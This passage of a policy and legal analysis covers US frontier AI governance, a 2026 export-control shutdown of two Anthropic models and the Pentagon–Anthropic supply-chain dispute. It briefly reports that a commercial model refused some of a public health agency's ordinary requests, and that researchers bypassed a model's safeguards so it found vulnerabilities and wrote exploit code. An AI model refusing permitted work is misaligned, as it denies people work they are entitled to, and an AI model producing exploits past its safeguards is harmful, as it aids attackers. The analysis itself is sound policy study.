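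Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach suits risks that testing before release misses, because a duty on the company can cover how it protects its model weights, what its staff do with unreleased models and how fast its research is moving, even before there is a product. Its weakness is that it can miss a small company that copies a dangerous model or reproduces one cheaply. California's criteria, which combine computing power and revenue, are partly entity-based and have the same weakness.

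Several proposals in the US Congress would go beyond voluntary testing. The Congressional Research Service cites two of them. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a House bill, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft covers transparency and security testing for frontier AI. Conner describes two others, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at a system with legal safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee also planned to consider frontier AI legislation.

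Kupor objects that legislation would assume "a static set of knowledge" and soon be obsolete. California's law avoids this by requiring each company to keep its own safety plan up to date. Congress could likewise require testing but let CAISSI choose the tests. For that to work, CAISSI would need a permanent director and far more than $10 million a year.

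## Stopping a release: export controls and the June 2026 shutdown

Voluntary testing doesn't require a developer to act on a danger the government finds, and no US statute lets an agency block an AI model simply because it is unsafe. In June 2026 the Trump administration turned to export law instead, and two of the world's most capable models went offline worldwide.

### How export control works

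The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations govern exports of dual-use goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the intended use. Exporting without a required licence can be a crime.

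The rules also apply inside the United States. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens controlled chip designs at an office in California, the law treats this as an export to Canada, called a "deemed export". A deemed export can occur whenever a company releases controlled technology or source code to a "foreign person", roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident.

BIS usually publishes its controls in a list, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

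### The encryption precedent

The United States had tried to control code before. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition. In the early 1990s it told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995 (*Bernstein v. United States*). During the case, the government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list but still required licences.

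In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so the First Amendment's protection of free speech applied to it. The panel did not hold that all software is speech. It found the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint because officials could refuse permission without clear criteria, a firm deadline or proper court review. The full appeals court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. A court dismissed the suit in 2003. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech but that the government may still regulate it for strong enough reasons.

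The precedent therefore helps both the government and AI companies. According to Tech Policy Press, the encryption disputes settled that the government can control intangible code. But the 1999 panel objected to the discretion that the licensing system gave officials, and a private letter with no published standard gives them even more. An AI company would still have a harder case to make than Bernstein, because he wanted to publish ideas that other people could read, and people don't read model weights to learn what their author thinks.

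Encryption controls also often failed to stop software from spreading abroad. The rules let Americans export code printed in a book but not the same code on a disk, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt it. A hosted AI model is easier to control because its developer can switch it off.

### From the release to the letter of 12 June

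Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for helping organisations find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

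Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the White House and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy brought up the finding on a call about something else, and that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's. But in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

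Senior officials met on Friday morning. A person close to Anthropic said the officials first asked for Dario Amodei around noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes. Over three calls, they pressed him to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He argued that the bypass was narrow and that the officials had misunderstood the risk. The government then set a 90-minute deadline, according to Herrera and Nolan.

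The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence for any export or transfer of either model, including release to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

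Lutnick's order restricted foreigners, but Americans lost the models too because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time. Blocking internet connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States. According to some reports, Anthropic chose to withdraw the models completely. It could have tried to sort its users by nationality, but every mistake would have risked criminal or civil penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that shutting them out could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem.

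### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other public models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

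Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained offline. He removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the method reported by Amazon more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Mythos 5 stayed limited to selected partners. Anthropic restored it first to a group of US organisations and kept working with the government to restore it to the others, even though export law no longer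 required permission.

The dispute also led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. These promises did not apply to its competitors.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes a case for stopping the export first and settling the technical dispute later. Officials had to decide within hours about a model whose abilities its developer considered dangerous. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 was the same model behind a set of safeguards. Officials therefore had good reason to take a report of a hole in the safeguards seriously. They could restore the model if suspending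 it proved to be a mistake, but they could not undo attacks that resulted from leaving it online.

The administration also denied acting on a rival executive's word. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). David Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Amodei had refused to fix it. IAPP quoted another official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". That remark is consistent with a dispute that began around noon and ended with a letter shortly after five, and with Anthropic's complaint that it had no warning before Friday.

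Lutnick's letter also cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters (2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about Fable. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a partner list that officials had approved. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

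Anthropic replied that, in its own tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, even its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the shutdown denied attackers almost nothing. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models, so other researchers with the Amazon report could check its results. The government has published no comparable evidence. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's testing office, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

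On the public evidence, the finding justified an urgent investigation but not an 18-day worldwide shutdown. Secret evidence about Chinese access might have justified stronger action. But concern about who was using Mythos would be a better reason to tighten limits on Mythos and its partners than to withdraw Fable from the public.

Critics suspected that the controls were retaliation against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. Commerce sent no such letter to other developers whose models had similar abilities. R Street, a free-market think tank, objected to the selective use of export controls against a "disfavored firm". Sacks denied any connection with the earlier quarrel. The evidence of retaliation is circumstantial, but retaliation is hard to rule out because the government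 has published no standard for when it imposes such controls.

### Does using a model export anything?

Suppose someone in France types a question into Fable 5. The model runs on a server in the United States and sends only its answer to France. The legality of Lutnick's order depends largely on whether anything in this exchange counts as an export.

Export law applies more easily to a model's weights than to its other parts, but the weights stay on the server when people use the model. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights would cover foreign employees who handle them, but not ordinary users.

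The order went further and covered access to the running models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating access as a "release" of technology is a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Fable users never see the weights, source code or design. BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the agency's website.

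The government's best argument is based on distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access may amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard analysis responds that the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs of ordinary software, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because distillation may work much better than reconstructing source code does.

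The government could also argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. If Fable explained how to build a cyberattack tool, the explanation might be information "necessary" to develop a controlled item. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, and Just Security has separately argued that frontier models can probably generate information that export law already restricts. The theory supports a ban on particular answers better than a ban on a whole model, because most of a model's answers don't contain such information. Lutnick did not say in his letter which controlled items the models could help make.

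The two legal authorities cited in the letter also have problems. The first lets BIS require licences where there is an unacceptable risk of use by military intelligence services in certain countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, including allies. The second is a power in the 2018 Act to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for such technology. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications do. He was describing these letters in general, and did not clearly answer whether Commerce had followed the Act's process.

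In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is only modest evidence of that, because lawmakers sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework plausible on its face. The later analyses, based on the letter's text, suggest that the control on access has a much weaker legal basis than a control on weights would have had.

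### The suit that never reached a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, used Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in a federal court in Washington and, The Next Web (2026) reported, asked the judge to cancel the order. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the models' output was informational material, which a separate statute on emergency economic powers protects from control. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance.

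Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. As a result, no court decided whether using a model is an export. The firm also notes that the letter lifting the controls gave no criteria for reimposing them and no right to a hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane had a client's interest in making that criticism, but the gap is real. An order can do most of its commercial damage before a court can reach a judgment, and the government can end the case by withdrawing the order.

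### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, wants Congress to replace such improvised orders with a permanent system. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes an independent agency built around the Commerce Department's testing office. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release, and outside experts would check the results. If someone reported an acute danger after release, the agency would have 72 hours to test that specific claim before it could issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency obtained independent confirmation and published written reasons within 30 days. Companies could challenge the agency's decisions in court.

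The remedies would depend on what the reviewers found:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A fix and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what misusers can do | Conditional release, narrower access and more record-keeping |
| A highly dangerous ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

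Anthropic's account would place Amazon's finding in the first row of the table, where the listed remedy is roughly the new filter, while the government's account would place it in the third or fourth. The disagreement can't be resolved from the table, but a 72-hour test might have resolved it. A company can carry out even the remedies in the third row, such as limiting who may use a model's hacking abilities. The June order instead made access depend on users' nationality, which Anthropic could not check.

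The proposed review before release would probably have made less difference. Anthropic says that the US government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the shutdown, which lasted 18 days. The main benefits would come from the quick test and the milder remedies, but a dangerous model could stay online for three days while officials checked the claim.

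Opponents say the industry would capture such an agency or politicians would use it against their enemies. Rasser replies that this already happened in June, when a company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a shutdown without a published finding. To limit the danger, he proposes fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders, public findings, conflict-of-interest rules, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. The agency would also expire unless Congress renewed it.

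He goes too far in claiming that the risk of capture would be "strictly less" than it is now. The June order affected one company for less than three weeks. A captured agency with power over every frontier release could favour large developers for years, and its decisions would look more legitimate. Fixed terms protect officials only if courts stop a president from removing them early, and the Trump administration has argued that presidents may dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Written reasons and access to a court are stronger safeguards because they work even when the officials are biased. A sensible first step would be for Congress to require both for emergency orders, without creating the 30-day review.

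The proposal would also need money. Rasser cites plans for $84 million to $100 million a year, at least eight times what the testing office receives.

### Export controls as a threat

The administration has shown little interest in giving up the discretion it used in June. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow Executive Order 14409's supposedly voluntary route to release.

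Emil Michael, who is responsible for the Super Intelligence Force's relations with AI companies, was blunter. In October, just after the force's first meeting, he told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep uncooperative companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited the old limits on encryption as a precedent and said the Justice Department could also take enforcement action. He added that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw its model.

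Without a statute, a government needs some leverage over a company that ignores a serious danger, and Michael's threat provides it. But the authority Lutnick used depends on the risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain or use an item. A company's refusal to cooperate does not create that risk by itself, so a court might reject an order that officials plainly issued as punishment.

The threat could also discourage companies from using the incident-reporting system that Michael is building. The June shutdown showed developers that one report about a model can lead to its removal from the market within a day. Companies will report more readily if they can expect the remedy to be no broader than the problem.

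## Buying AI, and who decides how it may be used

The US government both oversees AI companies and buys from them, and a contract for a model has to specify what officials may do with it. Congress has passed few laws on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies may use AI, so a supplier and a procurement office can decide, in a privately negotiated clause, whether an agency may use a model to monitor Americans or select targets.

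### Usage policies and "any lawful use"

A usage policy lists what a supplier's customers agree not to do with its product. OpenAI (2024) banned the use of its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and had its own staff review each proposed national security use. Anthropic wrote a policy for the Pentagon that was looser than the one for its commercial customers. That policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

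An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's own limits on how its AI may be used. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put one in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Kris notes that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, has adopted a similar policy. Officials must still obey the Constitution, statutes and the law of war, but the Pentagon itself writes some of the rules that define lawful use. Its directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite the directive without congressional approval.

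Suppose an intelligence analyst wants a model to combine social media posts with location records her agency bought from data brokers into a profile of every resident of an American city. A usage policy against mass surveillance forbids this even if it is legal. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the agency's lawyers decide whether it is allowed, and US law often lets agencies buy such records without a warrant.

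### What a supplier can do after the sale

A technology company can keep more control over its product after a sale than a tank manufacturer can. How much control it keeps depends on who runs the product.

| What the government buys | What the supplier can do afterwards |
|---|---|
| A tank | Withhold spare parts, repairs and further sales |
| A service that the supplier runs, such as cloud storage or satellite internet | Restrict or stop the service at any time |
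| A copy of an AI model on the government's own systems | Withhold new versions, or train them to behave differently |

The Pentagon's version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, belongs in the last row. After handing it over, Anthropic could not see officials' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its usage policy was a written promise that the company had no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. But models improve quickly, and an agency that keeps an old version soon falls behind, so a supplier that can withhold or change the next version still has some power.

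A model's training can also impose limits that nobody negotiated. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

### Google, Starlink and Microsoft

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone video with AI, and hired Google to help. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and it adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped both commitments in February 2025, and that December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. After Google left Maven, Palantir took on much of the work,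 and US forces were using Palantir's Maven system when missiles hit the school in Minab.

The facts about Starlink are harder to establish. Ukraine's army came to depend on the service soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk originally said that Musk ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian naval drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on, because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, so the better-supported version is that Musk declined to extend coverage.

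In a second incident, Musk may have actually withdrawn service. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he ordered Starlink coverage cut in areas including parts of the Kherson region during Ukraine's counteroffensive in late September 2022, and that Ukrainian troops lost contact with one another. Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the order, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The dispute remains publicly unresolved. If the report is right, one executive interrupted an allied army's communications during an attack, which is much more serious than refusing to expand coverage. The Pentagon announced a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in June 2023 but did not publish its terms.

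In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, found support for parts of the report, and in September cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some storage and AI services. It continued its other work for Israel. President Trump complained about the decision, according to Kris. Microsoft learned of the apparent violation from journalists, which suggests that even a company that runs the servers may not know when a customer breaks its usage policy.

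The effect of each refusal depended on whether the customer had an alternative. The Pentagon replaced Google, and the Israeli unit had reportedly moved its recordings elsewhere before Microsoft acted. Ukraine had no comparable satellite network to use instead.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Anthropic was a trusted supplier until early 2026. The Pentagon had cleared it to support top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were in force throughout, and officials had not treated them as a security risk.

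The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

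Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, had two complaints that went beyond the wording. He said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael concluded that the company might disable its software. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

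Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

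### Two statutes and two designations

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier that endangers its systems. Hegseth used two laws with similar purposes but different definitions, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 (a 2018 law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
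| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

The formal designations were much narrower than what Trump and Hegseth had announced online. Section 3252 applies only to procurement for national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command. The Justice Department conceded in court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under a general licence, they could even use it to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon told them not to on other grounds.

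Customers reacted before these clarifications came. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies stopped using Claude within days, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. The government did not rebut this estimate.

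### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the section 3252 designation and the two orders on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

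Lin's final ruling in August went against the government on almost every point. She held that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under section 3252, which did not allow him to order a general boycott, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Michael had written in a four-page memorandum that the risk was rising because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assign such assessments to the undersecretary for intelligence. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch off Claude during an operation, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded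 his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later under the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive, and wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not shut down a model remotely, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not rely on old versions "trapped in amber". The majority treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

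Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from surrounding words such as "sabotage", and so covers only deceptive and subversive acts. On the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security threat by openly enforcing a restriction that the Pentagon dislikes. Any company that replaced Anthropic would likewise have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or be called a threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers.

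The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition, but they are much harder to reconcile on free speech. The timing partly supports the government's position, because Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract clause. But Amodei had already criticised military uses of AI in an essay and an interview, and a dispute over a clause doesn't explain a ban on all business with every military contractor. The contract may well have started the dispute while anger at Anthropic's public stance made the response harsher.

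The D.C. Circuit's definition is also very broad. Every developer shapes its models through training, and every large model is to some extent unpredictable. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description also applies to competing models.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic complains that an American company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing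 because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In early December, the designation under the 2018 law still shut Anthropic out of the Pentagon's systems, though Lin's ruling protected it against the wider boycott. If Anthropic wins on rehearing, it may be too late to recover the business. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that in September the Pentagon was close to completing its move to other suppliers.

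### OpenAI's agreement and Memorandum 11

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic. The extracts it published allow use for "all lawful purposes" and prohibit the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

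These terms sound close to what Anthropic wanted, but the contract's limit on weapons would loosen if the Pentagon relaxed its policy on human control. Amodei called OpenAI's technical safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI said it would run its models from the cloud, keep control of their safeguards and involve its own engineers with security clearances. If it does, it will have more practical power over the Pentagon's use of its models than Anthropic had over Claude. Under the D.C. Circuit's definition, that power could make OpenAI a supply-chain risk too.

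National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the directive of 5 June 2026 against suppliers' limits on government use, made the Pentagon's position a wider government policy, so an agency can drop a supplier over its usage policy without calling it a security threat. Such a decision is easier to defend in court, because even Lin accepted that the government may choose its suppliers. The directive also makes it harder for any one company to hold out, since the company could lose many government customers at once.

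The government has not treated Anthropic as too dangerous to work with. In April, while it was defending the designations, White House officials and Amodei discussed joint work on Mythos, and the NSA and NASA reportedly began using the model.

### Who should set the limits

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supports the administration, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His argument is strong when applied to combat. If five suppliers each had their own definition of an autonomous weapon, a commander would have to know which model was running before giving an order, and a supplier could change its definition after a change of management. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain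 risk label on Anthropic* that the D.C. Circuit's majority put the principle in constitutional terms, saying it is for the President and the defence secretary to "determine how best to balance the competing risks". This keeps the decision accountable to voters, who can remove a president who gets the balance wrong.

Anthropic's side can first argue that sellers are ordinarily free to refuse a sale. The company's limit on autonomous weapons also partly reflects the model's reliability, much as an aircraft maker limits how much its plane can carry. Anthropic built and tested the model, so it may know better than a general how often the model fails. Its limit on surveillance responds to a gap in the law. When Congress wrote the existing rules, an agency needed many analysts to make sense of millions of people's records, and the labor required protected people's privacy even where the law did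 not. AI removes much of that labor. "Any lawful use" therefore permits whatever Congress has not yet considered, and voters are unlikely to object to uses that are kept secret.

The two arguments are mostly about different questions, so neither refutes the other. The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but not a good reason to stop a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude in its accounts department. Anthropic's argument about surveillance shows that somebody should set a limit, but a private contract is a poor place for that limit because the next supplier can sign a contract without it. Congress could set one that protects Americans whichever model an agency buys. Kris similarly writes that rejecting private limits on the state "may require more robust public-law limits".

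### Kris's proposals for limiting both sides

Kris thinks companies have too much power over security policy and that governments have begun to coerce them. He offers examples of remedies for both problems, not a finished programme.

To reduce companies' power, Kris would first have the government use several suppliers in each major programme. The Pentagon planned to give its huge JEDI cloud contract to one company, but later replaced it with a contract shared among four companies. Kris accepts that coordinating several suppliers is less efficient, but no single refusal could then stop an operation, as Starlink's could in Ukraine. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, so it already had some of this protection. Having several suppliers helps less when one model is far ahead of the rest, or when every supplier objects to the same use. Kris would also fund alternatives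 where one company dominates, and have officials weigh security risks when they review mergers.

Contracts could also guarantee support for as long as the government uses a product, as British procurement rules now emphasise. A satellite or cloud supplier, for example, could not cut coverage without notice. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, which suggests roughly how long such a guarantee would need to last. This is a much milder demand than "any lawful use", because it would not force a company to develop new uses it objects to. Kris would go further and limit or forbid private restrictions on what the state does with the products it buys.

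Kris suggests that, in extreme cases, the government regulate essential companies directly, either through a new type of corporation with specified security duties or as public utilities, much as it once regulated AT&T. That model suits AI less well than it suited a telephone monopoly whose service changed slowly, while several AI developers compete and replace their models every few months. It could also leave companies with no freedom to refuse.

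Kris's remedies for government coercion begin with disclosure. US law already requires officials to report some informal agreements with foreign governments and other foreign bodies, and Kris would reduce the exceptions. At home, he would require public reports of large benefits or penalties that officials give particular companies in side deals. Contracts could guarantee access for auditors and protect employees who report abuses. Disclosure would help with an agreement such as OpenAI's, of which the public has seen only extracts, though parts of a classified contract would have to stay secret. Kris warns that disclosure does little good against corruption that officials don't bother to hide.

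Legal protection would let companies act on the information. Courts already limit the government's power to require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, and Kris would write a stronger version of that rule into statute. He would also make it easier to sue federal officials for violating constitutional rights. Federal law lets people bring such claims against state and local officials, but the Supreme Court has made them very difficult to bring against federal officials. Another option is a new right to sue over coercion or retaliation.

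A new right to sue might not have helped Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, because the court found no retaliation. Congress could help the next supplier more directly by amending the 2018 law to require deception or hostile intent for a finding of supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could then no longer treat limits that a company openly insists on as sabotage, though it could still refuse to buy from that company.

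## Protecting AI companies from spies and thieves

The supply-chain laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic are aimed mainly at foreign spies and saboteurs, who also target AI companies. Government and industry want much the same thing here, because companies don't want their products stolen and the government doesn't want rival states to have them.

### What thieves can take

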